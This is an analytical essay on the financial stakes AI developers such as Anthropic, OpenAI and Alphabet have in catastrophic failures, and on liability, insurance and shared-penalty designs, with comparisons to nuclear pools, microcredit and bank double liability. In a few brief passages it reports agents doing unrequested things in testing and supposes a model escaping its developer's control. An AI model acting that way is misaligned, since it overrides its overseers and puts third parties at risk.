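At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The share sale raised $81 billion, some of which went to existing shareholders, so the company now has at most about $200 billion in cash. More than 85% of its value is therefore an estimate of future earnings. That estimate can change quickly. The first trades briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

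Restraint could lower the estimate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic told investors that delaying, restricting or withholding a model for safety reasons could hurt its competitive position. In Mowshowitz's reading of the same filing, Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that helps to improve itself, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. People who bought the shares on that basis paid partly for the expectation that Anthropic would develop AI quickly.

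Nobody has measured how much a voluntary delay would cost, but investors' reactions to slower growth give some idea. When Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by only 45% over three months, prediction markets lowered the company's expected value by about 4%, as Mowshowitz reports. That is about $60 billion. Alphabet's value fell much more after revenue from Google Search grew by 12% instead of the expected 15%, though investors were also worried about the company's spending.

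Anthropic's valuation is most of what it would lose in a disaster, and it also determines how much the company would lose by slowing down. If every rival slowed down too, the delay would presumably cost less, because no developer would lose its place. The shrinking stake is therefore mainly an argument against slowing down alone.

OpenAI is in a more difficult position. It lost $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026. At that rate, the $20 billion it now hopes to raise would last just over five months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue did not grow between the end of September and the end of November. If a delay made investors unwilling to lend or buy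 shares, OpenAI could fail even without an accident.

### Limited liability and harm beyond a company's means

Shareholders can lose the value of their shares but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. This limited liability can make a gamble attractive to them even when it destroys value overall.

Suppose a developer has assets of 100 and owes 90 to lenders and suppliers, so its shares are worth 10. If it proceeds cautiously, nothing changes. If it races, its assets are equally likely to grow to 140 or fall to zero. Racing reduces the average value of the assets from 100 to 70. But the shares are worth 50 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails, so their average value rises from 10 to 25. If the gamble fails, the lenders and suppliers bear 90 of the 100 lost. A developer with large non-cancellable contracts and little cash is closest to this example.

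Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed a similar effect for harm to outsiders. Under strict liability, a party that could cause more harm than it can pay for takes too little care, because it can lose no more than its assets.

Suppose a company worth 100 could cause harm of 1,000. A precaution that lowers the probability of the accident by one percentage point is worth 10 to society but only 1 to the company's owners. They would refuse to pay 2 for it, although it would save five times its cost. The owners stand to lose at most a tenth of the harm, and less if insurance would pay part of the bill or the company has moved assets out of creditors' reach.

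The share of the harm that a real developer's owners weigh can differ greatly from the share that victims could collect. If Anthropic owed damages of $2 trillion, its cash would cover at most a tenth, even if its suppliers claimed nothing. But its owners would lose the whole company, worth $1.5 trillion at the sale price, giving them reason to weigh up to three quarters of the harm. The company's value beyond its cash would disappear in the bankruptcy without compensating anybody.

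Developers with high valuations therefore have more incentive to avoid liability than their ability to pay damages would suggest. Even so, a catastrophe that cost a year of world output would do more than $100 trillion in damage, about 70 times Anthropic's value. A collective contingency has the same limit, because no arrangement can make a company lose more than it is worth.

### What insurers will cover

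Insurance could in principle pay victims what a developer cannot, but little is available for the largest risks. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a news report, says OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million is only 0.025% of the valuation OpenAI is seeking, and a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle claims over pirated books. EconoFact notes that Anthropic was reportedly paying part of that settlement from its own funds.

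According to EconoFact, insurers lack reliable data for predicting AI losses and fear that the losses could be extremely large. Many cyber and general business liability policies already cover some harm from AI, and some insurers have tried to limit their exposure by excluding it. More experience might not solve the problem quickly. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers still have no good way to verify how carefully their customers protect themselves.

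This lack of cover increases a developer's stake in losses it can afford, because it has to pay for its own accidents. More insurance could make it more or less careful. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), compulsory cover tends to strengthen the incentive to take care when insurers can observe how much care a customer takes, and to weaken it when they cannot. If the premium stays the same whether or not a developer tests its models, avoiding insured losses no longer gives the developer a financial reason to test them.

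### Owners, founders and staff

The companies in the table also own parts of each other. The State of AI reports that Google holds roughly 14% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $210 billion at the sale price, or 9% of Alphabet's value. Alphabet also owns shares in SpaceX, and their fall in value contributed to an $8.7 billion paper loss in the third quarter. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by April 2026 and then promised up to $25 billion more, according to Inter Capital.

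An investor who owned equal parts of every developer and controlled them all would have a much stronger interest in shared safety than any one developer has. In the earlier five-player example with a 5% risk, this owner would pay for the three contributions once the further asset exceeded 20, well below the value at which any single player would. The owner would also have no reason to race, since it would win the prize whichever company came first.

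Google is far from being such an owner. If $10 billion of profit moved from Anthropic to Google, Google's shareholders would lose $1.4 billion through their stake in Anthropic but still gain $8.6 billion overall. Anthropic's corporate investors also can't easily make it slow down. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, while a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

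Some investors also profit when Anthropic grows quickly. In return for Amazon's investment, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing services over ten years. It also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can leave with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic paid that much throughout the third quarter, it provided about half of the revenue of SpaceX's AI division. SpaceX would therefore lose a great deal if Anthropic were ruined, but would also lose if Anthropic slowed down and needed fewer computers.

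The people who make the decisions may have little of their own money at stake. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of votes through a share that carries no right to profits, although they have other shares that do. A trust elects most of the company's directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Larger shareholder losses would not directly deter such trustees. Mowshowitz thinks that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, so the financial interests of staff still matter.

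Staff paid in shares often have most of their wealth in one company. An ordinary investor can spread the risk, but an engineer with 90% of their savings in Anthropic shares would lose nearly everything if the company went bankrupt. They would also gain more than most people if the company did well in the AI race. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave commercial pressure as one reason companies continue to build technology they believe could cause human extinction.

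Staff can also reduce their exposure by selling shares. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. Elon Musk, however, cannot sell any SpaceX shares until 2027. An owner who sells before a disaster avoids the loss, unless the buyers feared the disaster and paid less for the shares. How long owners must keep their shares can therefore matter as much as how many they hold.

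### Companies with other businesses

Alphabet seems to have the kind of outside wealth that makes a player more willing to contribute. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts the operating profit of Alphabet's cloud division, which sells much of its AI, at $11.1 billion, just over a quarter of the company's total. Most of the rest comes from search, advertising and other services.

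But only a disaster that damaged the wider economy would destroy these businesses. A smaller accident might even help them if it led to a ban on some AI products. Investors worry that AI will take customers from Google Search, so a ban could protect it. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it would probably keep most of its business under such a ban.

Alphabet is moving more of its wealth into AI. It expects capital spending of $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027, and this spending already exceeds the cash its operations bring in. SpaceX has gone further. Its AI division brought in just over half of the company's revenue in the third quarter, and EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) shows that the division accounted for 84% of SpaceX's capital spending. As AI makes up more of a conglomerate's business, the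 conglomerate's incentives become more like those of a company that only develops AI.

Alphabet is also unusually exposed to other companies' failures. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has guaranteed $98.5 billion of payments for other companies' data centres and power equipment, which it would have to cover if the tenants could not pay. If a disaster bankrupted several AI companies, Alphabet might owe part of that money whoever had caused it. The guarantees therefore create a shared risk, though nobody designed them for safety. They would also cost Alphabet money if the tenants failed because AI development had slowed down, so they do not clearly encourage caution.

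### Three sizes of failure

How much an arranged penalty adds depends on what is left after the failure. Suppose developers had agreed that each would forfeit $100 billion if a serious accident happened:

| Failure | Added loss for a specialist's owners | Added loss for a conglomerate's owners |
|---|---|---|
| Incident that hurts the whole sector | $100bn | $100bn |
| Disaster that bankrupts AI developers | nothing, unless they had put in new money | up to $100bn |
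| Catastrophe after which nobody can collect | nothing | nothing |

In a sector-wide incident, an AI agent might do serious damage and leave every developer with lawsuits and stricter rules. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats this as a real investment risk that grows as agents receive more autonomy. Rijo reports Alphabet's disclosure that its agents have sometimes done things in testing that nobody asked them to do. The companies would survive such an incident with lower valuations, so they could still pay the penalty, and all of it would add to their losses.

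If a disaster bankrupts a specialist AI developer, its owners lose their whole investment with or without the penalty. Posting a bond from the company's existing cash would ensure that victims received that money before suppliers did, but it would increase the owners' loss only if they had to put in new money to fund it. If a conglomerate's other businesses kept it solvent, the penalty would still add to its owners' loss.

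A penalty would add nothing to what developers would lose in a catastrophe such as human extinction. Some developers worry most about this outcome, so they already believe their own lives are at stake. According to Nolan, Dario Amodei puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. City AM reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

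### A rough calculation for two developers

The earlier condition for contributing can now take real numbers, though only rough ones. A developer gains on average if

q × r(a + b) ≥ c,

where q is the probability that it is pivotal. The calculation uses these assumptions:

- The specialist is worth $1.5 trillion, like Anthropic at its sale price. All of this comes from AI, so b is $1,500 billion and a is zero.
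- The conglomerate is worth $2.3 trillion, like Alphabet. Half depends on AI and half does not, so a and b are each $1,150 billion. The even split is a guess.
- If developers do too little, a disaster happens with probability r and destroys the full value of both companies. A pivotal contribution removes this risk.
- A delay costs 4% of the value of the AI business, the same proportion as the fall in Anthropic's expected value after its disappointing quarter. That is $60 billion for the specialist and $46 billion for the conglomerate.
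- The alternative contribution is $1 billion for shared safety research.
- Owners care only about their average wealth, and insurance pays nothing.

The table shows how likely each developer must think it is that its contribution will decide the outcome:

| Believed risk, r | Specialist, delay | Conglomerate, delay | Specialist, $1bn of research | Conglomerate, $1bn of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
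| 1% | never worthwhile | never worthwhile | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 80% | 40% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 16% | 8% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Both companies already have enough at stake to justify spending a billion dollars on research, even if they think the risk is modest and their contribution probably won't be decisive. If a developer refuses to pay that much, it probably isn't because it has too little to lose. It may think the danger is negligible, the research won't help, or somebody else will pay for it.

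A delay is much harder to justify. If the specialist believes the risk is 10%, it must think it has at least a 40% chance of being pivotal, just above the 37.5% maximum in the earlier five-player game when nobody knew which players would contribute. It would therefore refuse to delay unless it had an agreement with its rivals, or at least a good idea of what they would do. If it believes the risk is 25%, it could be willing to delay without an agreement.

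The conglomerate's advantage depends entirely on whether the disaster would destroy its other businesses. If those businesses survived unharmed, the conglomerate would need the same chance of being pivotal as the specialist. If search and advertising gained $115 billion from AI's troubles, the required chance at a 10% risk would rise from 20% to 44%.

The results also depend on the cost of delay, the weakest assumption. If the risk is 10% and a delay would cost 1% of the specialist's value, a 10% chance of being pivotal would be enough to justify the delay. If the delay would cost 10%, the specialist would have to be certain of being pivotal. As in the earlier equilibrium analysis, a higher share price would not change these figures, but it would make the research easier to justify.

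Adding to the stake makes little difference to the decision about the large disaster. At a 10% risk, if the specialist's owners put another $100 billion of their own money at stake, the chance they need of being pivotal would fall from 40% to 37.5%. To halve the 40%, they would have to add $1.5 trillion or see evidence that persuaded them that the risk was 20% instead of 10%.

An arranged penalty could matter much more for a sector-wide incident. Suppose such an incident has a 20% chance of happening and would cost each developer 10% of its AI business but leave everything else unharmed. The specialist then expects to lose $30 billion, so it would refuse a delay costing $60 billion even if it were certain to be pivotal. A penalty of $150 billion would raise the expected loss to $60 billion, just enough to make the delay worthwhile. Anthropic could pay that, but doing so would use at least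 three quarters of its cash. The conglomerate would need a penalty of $115 billion, which is less than nine months of Alphabet's operating profit.

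## Arrangements that make firms pay for a shared failure

AI developers do not yet have to pay for a rival's accident, but owners of American nuclear reactors do. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what a reactor's owner could owe the public, in order to attract private investment, and a 1975 amendment made the whole industry share the cost of any large accident.

### The nuclear industry's shared premium

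The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) gives the current amounts. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, for an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all. If this looks like too little, they may owe a surcharge of up to 5%, and Congress would then decide whether to provide more. Federal rules spread the payments at about $25 million per reactor per year, so paying the full $158 million would take more than six years.

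Owners pay this "retrospective premium" only after an accident. It is an almost pure collective contingency, because owners owe the same amount for each reactor whether they caused the accident or have a perfect record.

The pool still leaves owners with a reason to free-ride. Suppose an inspection programme costing $5 million would lower the chance of a full-scale accident somewhere in the industry by a tenth of a percentage point. The programme would save the pool $15 million on average, but an owner with one reactor would save only $158,000 and an owner with twenty about $3.2 million, so neither would pay for it alone.

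No accident has triggered the shared premium. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 came closest. Private insurers had $140 million available and paid out about $71 million, including legal costs, so the other owners paid nothing.

The industry nevertheless began inspecting itself that same year, when it founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The chief executives see one another's grades at a private meeting, so a poor grade hurts a company's standing among its peers. It also means the company pays more to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders.

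The shared premium probably had little to do with this. It was only $5 million per reactor until 1988, and owners were far more afraid that another accident would turn the public and the regulator against every plant. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to that fear. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, while the shared premium stayed the same.

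Regulation changed at the same time. After Three Mile Island, the NRC demanded better training, redesigned control rooms and new emergency plans. It also made owners carry insurance, now at least $1.06 billion, for cleaning up their own sites. These changes reached every American reactor within a few years, so there is no group of similar reactors outside the pool to compare with those inside it.

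Peer inspection also seems to have needed a regulator's backing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO's criticism then helped bring about a change in the company's leadership. Most nuclear companies also sold electricity in separate territories, so a visiting engineer learned little that could win customers from the plant's owner, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would learn a great deal that could help OpenAI compete.

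### Borrowers who guarantee each other's loans

Microcredit provides better evidence about shared liability, because a lender can change the terms for some customers and not for others. In joint-liability lending, borrowers in a small group guarantee each other's loans. If one fails to repay, the rest must cover the debt or lose access to further credit. In theory, borrowers will choose reliable partners, watch how they use the money and pressure anyone who falls behind.

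*Group versus Individual Liability* (Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan, 2014) reports two randomised trials with a bank in the Philippines. In the first, the bank removed the shared guarantee from about half of its 169 existing lending centres. Three years later, default had not risen and the converted centres had attracted more borrowers. In the second, the bank offered loans in new areas, with the guarantee in some villages and without it in others. After two years, default did not differ between the two sets of villages, although fewer groups formed in those without the guarantee.

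The first trial could not test whether the guarantee helps people choose reliable partners, because the borrowers had already chosen theirs. The second trial could test this, and it found no effect on default. In both trials, however, borrowers still attended weekly meetings and presumably wanted another loan. These incentives may have been strong enough that the guarantee added little.

*Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance* (2013), by Fenella Carpena, Shawn Cole and colleagues, found a small benefit when a lender in India switched from individual to group liability. Borrowers became 6% less likely to miss a monthly payment. The lender did not make the switch at random, so this is weaker evidence than the Philippine trials, but a difference of that size could easily be real.

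Shared liability can also backfire, as Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate showed in a 1995 model. Suppose five borrowers each owe 100 and value their access to future loans at 150. If one cannot pay, the other four owe 125 each and will pay it to keep their credit. If two cannot pay, the remaining three owe about 167 each and are better off defaulting, even though each would have repaid an individual loan. An excessive penalty on AI developers could similarly push healthy companies into bankruptcy after a rival's disaster.

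The trials are only a rough guide to AI, because the borrowers were neighbours with small loans who did not lose customers to each other by being careful. But the trials raise the question of what a shared penalty would add once developers can already see one another's conduct and expect to deal with each other again.

### Bank owners who could lose more than their shares

Until the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks had double liability. If a national bank failed, someone holding shares with a face value of $100 could lose those shares and owe creditors up to $100 more. Shareholders paid only for their own bank's failure, so this history can show whether owners with more to lose take fewer risks, but not whether they will pay to make a rival safer.

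There is fairly good evidence that extra liability made banks more cautious. States set different liability rules for the banks they chartered, and *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Richard Grossman, 2001) found that banks whose shareholders had extra liability took less risk in normal times, but not during widespread financial distress. Kris Mitchener and Gary Richardson found in 2013 that banks in states with extra liability borrowed less relative to their capital and could survive larger losses on their loans. Neither comparison is conclusive, because cautious states may have both chosen stricter rules and had more cautious bankers.

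*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies something closer to an experiment. New laws in nineteenth-century New England protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the law took effect, so bankers who married later had less family wealth at risk. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest where the wife was rich, as we would expect if the size of the stake matters.

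Receivers of failed national banks recovered only about half of what they demanded from shareholders, according to a 1992 history by Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller.

From 1834, the branches of Indiana's state bank guaranteed each other's debts without limit, and a central board could inspect a branch and close it. Charles Calomiris reports in *Is Deposit Insurance Necessary?* (1990) that no branch failed in about thirty years. New York's Safety Fund, whose members owed only small, capped contributions, ran out of money after a series of failures in the early 1840s. Besides the unlimited guarantee and the board's powers, Indiana's system had few members, and its branches, like the nuclear companies, mostly served separate districts. Two state systems are too few to show which of these features mattered.

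### What people have proposed for AI

Most proposals for AI rely on individual liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil starts from the rule that someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it bites someone, even after taking every reasonable precaution. The law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous, and Weil would treat developing the most advanced AI the same way. Ketan Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, the more familiar negligence rule, under which victims must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

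Three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026 and are now drafting the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the later draft would impose a form of individual liability, making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A separate proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

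Other proposals would reduce what developers have at stake. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that developers certified by a private body under government oversight be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) goes further. It would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if the developer publishes a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

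Two proposals would make developers pay for each other's failures. Under Friedman's scheme, rivals would cover what a failed developer cannot pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry mutual modelled partly on NEIL. Developers would own the insurer and, in effect, insure one another against catastrophe. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

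The table compares the main designs. Posted bonds and escrowed shares (shares that a third party holds until certain conditions are met) can work either way, depending on the contract.

| Arrangement | Who pays after a disaster | Does a careful rival pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, including the SAFE AI Act's terms | The developer responsible | No |
| Compulsory insurance from outside insurers | The insurer, up to a limit | Only if premiums rise for everyone |
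| Shared residual liability | The developer responsible, then its rivals | Yes |
| Industry mutual | The members' common fund | Yes |
| Posted bond or escrowed shares | Whoever posted them | Only if any member's failure triggers forfeiture |
| Catastrophe bond | Outside investors | No, though its next bond may cost more |

### Who decides that a failure has happened

Under strict liability, victims must still prove in court that a particular model caused the harm. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that developers reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to establish liability easily. The draft SAFE AI Act adds the question of whether an action was unintended, and the best evidence on that is usually in the developer's own records. The draft would also place government evaluators inside the companies, and they might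 be able to supply independent evidence.

Courts are also slow. Litigation over Three Mile Island ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident, and a developer could train many generations of models in that time. Insurers did, however, advance living expenses to evacuated families within days.

A pool needs its own definition of failure. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over which "AI incidents" qualify for insurance and how much cover each should have. A reactor accident has a known location and owner, but an AI disaster might involve one company's model, another company's software and a criminal who manipulated both. A Future of Life Institute (2026) model bill on product liability would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with shares based on each one's contribution to the harm. This would divide liability within one product's supply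 chain, but it would not make rival developers pay.

In Friedman's scheme, the simplest trigger is the responsible developer's inability to pay. Everyone can observe a bankruptcy, but it comes late. Friedman's alternatives are a court judgment above a fixed sum, a fixed percentage of the developer's capacity to pay, or a decision by a public authority. An authority could act fastest, but every developer would have a financial reason to contest its findings.

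A bond works best when its trigger is hard to dispute. The Illinois bill contains some possible triggers, although its purpose is to limit liability. Tech Newsday reports that the bill's critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. Investigators can count deaths and damage quickly. Such a trigger would not cover a model that escaped its developer's control for a week but harmed nobody.

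### Paying while someone can still collect

Liability for near misses may matter most, since nobody will be left to sue or pay after the worst disasters. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) therefore proposes making developers strictly liable for harm from events that "cause or easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. Developers would have to carry insurance, and their total liability would be limited. Only the developer would be liable, not its suppliers or customers, so that insurers would know whose conduct to examine.

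Weil proposes larger punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of an accident that costs $1 billion and a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, for which nobody could collect damages. The expected loss is $10 million from the accident and $1 billion from the catastrophe. To make the developer take both into account, a court would have to charge it $101 billion after the smaller accident, with $1 billion as compensation and $100 billion as punitive damages for having risked the catastrophe.

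The 0.01% figure is very hard to estimate. If the true figure were 0.001%, the right punitive award would be $10 billion instead of $100 billion. A jury would have to choose between these awards with almost no data, and the larger one could bankrupt the developer. Weil's approach is still better in one respect than every arrangement that charges developers only after a catastrophe, when the charge can't be collected and so can't influence them. It charges them for a warning, and even an imperfect charge at that stage can change their behaviour.

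Shared residual liability improves the chance of collecting after a disaster if courts still function. Suppose a disaster costs $1 trillion and the responsible developer can pay $200 billion. Four equally sized rivals would split the remaining $800 billion and owe $200 billion each, which is about the most cash Anthropic could have held after its share sale. The disaster would probably also lower their share prices and make lenders nervous just as they had to pay. Nuclear companies could pay their much smaller premiums from electricity sales, which would continue at most other plants unless regulators closed them.

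A cash bond avoids this problem because the money is already in a separate account, but escrowed shares can lose their value in the disaster itself. If a developer places $50 billion of its shares in escrow and a disaster cuts their value by 80%, victims receive $10 billion. However, escrow stops founders and staff from selling before a disaster, and if a near miss triggers forfeiture, the shares may still be worth something. Escrowed shares are therefore better suited to deterring owners than to compensating victims.

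Catastrophe bonds also set cash aside in advance, in a trust that holds the investors' money until the bond ends or a defined disaster happens. Trout and colleagues note that this is expensive and that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Some advocates hope that the bond's interest rate would show how dangerous investors think a developer is. Trout and colleagues doubt this, because investors know far less than the developer and somebody must still assess the risk.

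A catastrophe bond can indirectly expose a developer to its rivals' failures. If a rival's accident raised the rate on the developer's next $10 billion bond from 8% to 12%, the developer would pay an extra $400 million a year, which is still much less than the cost of delaying a model.

The government could also cover some of the losses. Trout and colleagues propose layers like those of Price-Anderson, in which insurers pay first, the industry next and the state last. The state's layer would compensate victims, but it would deter developers only if they paid for it or met safety conditions in return. The government could require better security in exchange for its cover, and it could give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of AI models.

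### When a careful developer pays for a careless one

Two related objections to collective arrangements are unfairness and moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when others bear part of the loss. Strict liability avoids both problems among developers.

Friedman's reply on moral hazard is persuasive when the responsible developer must exhaust its own resources before its rivals pay. A developer that can pay at most $200 billion then loses that amount with or without the scheme. If rivals started paying once it had lost $50 billion, its owners would save up to $150 billion and might take less care. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' money as a loan that the developer must repay, so that earlier payments don't simply reward it. Earlier payments might be worthwhile if bankruptcy would put the developer's models in less responsible hands.

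Friedman's formula for dividing the cost is less convincing. It would charge each developer according to its riskiness, estimated from factors such as computing power, number of model parameters and AI revenue. These mostly measure size, so a developer that doubled its safety staff would owe the same share as before, while one that lost half its customers would owe less. Basing the charges on grades from independent inspectors would reward care better, as happens when INPO's grades affect insurance premiums.

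The effect on shared safety could still be large because there are so few developers. In the trillion-dollar example, lowering one rival's chance of disaster by a percentage point would save each of the other four $2 billion on average. Any one of them could justify spending $1 billion on a tool that did this, even if the others gave nothing. In the nuclear pool, the same reduction would save the owner of a single reactor only about $1.6 million. But each of the four developers would save the $2 billion without paying for the tool if another one bought it, so they would still need to agree on who pays.

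The calculation also assumes that developers believe they would have to pay. Friedman acknowledges that residual liability deters nobody if courts rarely find developers liable. A shield like the one in Illinois would therefore weaken both individual liability and any collective scheme built on it.

A mutual can adjust its charges more finely. It could require tests before a release, charge more for a model that fails them and spend part of its income on safety research that no single member would fund. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, that covers only catastrophic risks. Trout would bar pure captives (insurers owned by the company they insure) because a developer's own subsidiary would be unlikely to refuse it cover. Trout also doubts that the specialised insurer would appear unless the law required developers to buy cover.

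Critics of regulation by insurance can also point to cases, reported by Trout, in which insurers sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information to avoid liability. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but if its members were the five companies it inspected, they might all prefer a lenient inspector. An outside regulator, or traditional insurers with their own money at risk, would make lenient inspections harder to arrange.

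### Inspecting each other or hiding incidents

Each of these arrangements makes it more expensive for a developer to admit an incident. Suppose a developer must pay $10 billion if it reports a serious near miss, and has a 20% chance of being discovered if it stays silent. For reporting to be cheaper on average, the extra penalty for concealment would have to be more than $40 billion. If the chance of discovery were 50%, the extra penalty would only have to be more than $10 billion. Better inspection can therefore make a much smaller penalty sufficient.

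Collective contingency gives rivals a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to keep quiet about any that happen, because reporting one would trigger their own payments. The members of a mutual could end up inspecting each other thoroughly and telling the public nothing. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages operators to be frank, but the NRC has its own inspectors and does not depend on INPO's.

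One remedy is to separate learning from punishment. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database for less severe ones, modelled on NASA's aviation database. Developers could then report a small failure without losing a bond. Near misses that could easily have been catastrophic are harder to handle, because a penalty should cover them but they are also the events others most need to learn from. A reduced penalty for prompt reporting may be the best compromise.

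The SAFE AI Act would regulate AI developers from outside the industry. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), it would require incident reporting and impose civil penalties for violations. Government evaluators inside each company would also make incidents harder to hide. But the act would give rivals no stake in each other's failures, so they would have no new reason to inspect each other or share safety tools. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

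Auditors may arrive sooner, since Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If auditors applied the same tests to every developer and reported the results to a mutual or a regulator, developers could check on each other without seeing each other's secrets. Rivals would learn very little if each developer chose and paid its own auditor and kept the findings private.

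### The limits set by competition law

Agreements between rivals are suspect under American competition law, even when they have a good purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low prices lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. A court could reject an agreement among AI developers to delay their models on similar grounds, since it would limit what the developers offer customers.

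Agreements about safety practices carry less antitrust risk. Friedman expects joint audits and shared alignment tools to survive the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. To remove doubt, Friedman would include an explicit antitrust exemption in the law that creates shared liability. Many large American law firms already belong to mutuals that insure them against claims, even though they compete for clients.

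An AI mutual would raise harder questions about competition than a law firm's insurer does. If cover were compulsory, the mutual could keep a new developer out of the market by refusing to insure it. If the mutual charged more for rapid development, its members would in effect be charging each other for speed. That might make pacing possible, but it would also protect the profits of the companies setting the prices. Federal law partly exempts the business of insurance from competition law where states regulate it, but the exemption doesn't cover boycotts or coercion.

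It would be safer for Congress or a regulator, rather than the members, to set the limits on speed and the conditions for joining. The mutual could inspect its members and collect the money. Developers could then share safety research and accident reports under a narrow exemption, without discussing prices, customers or release dates.
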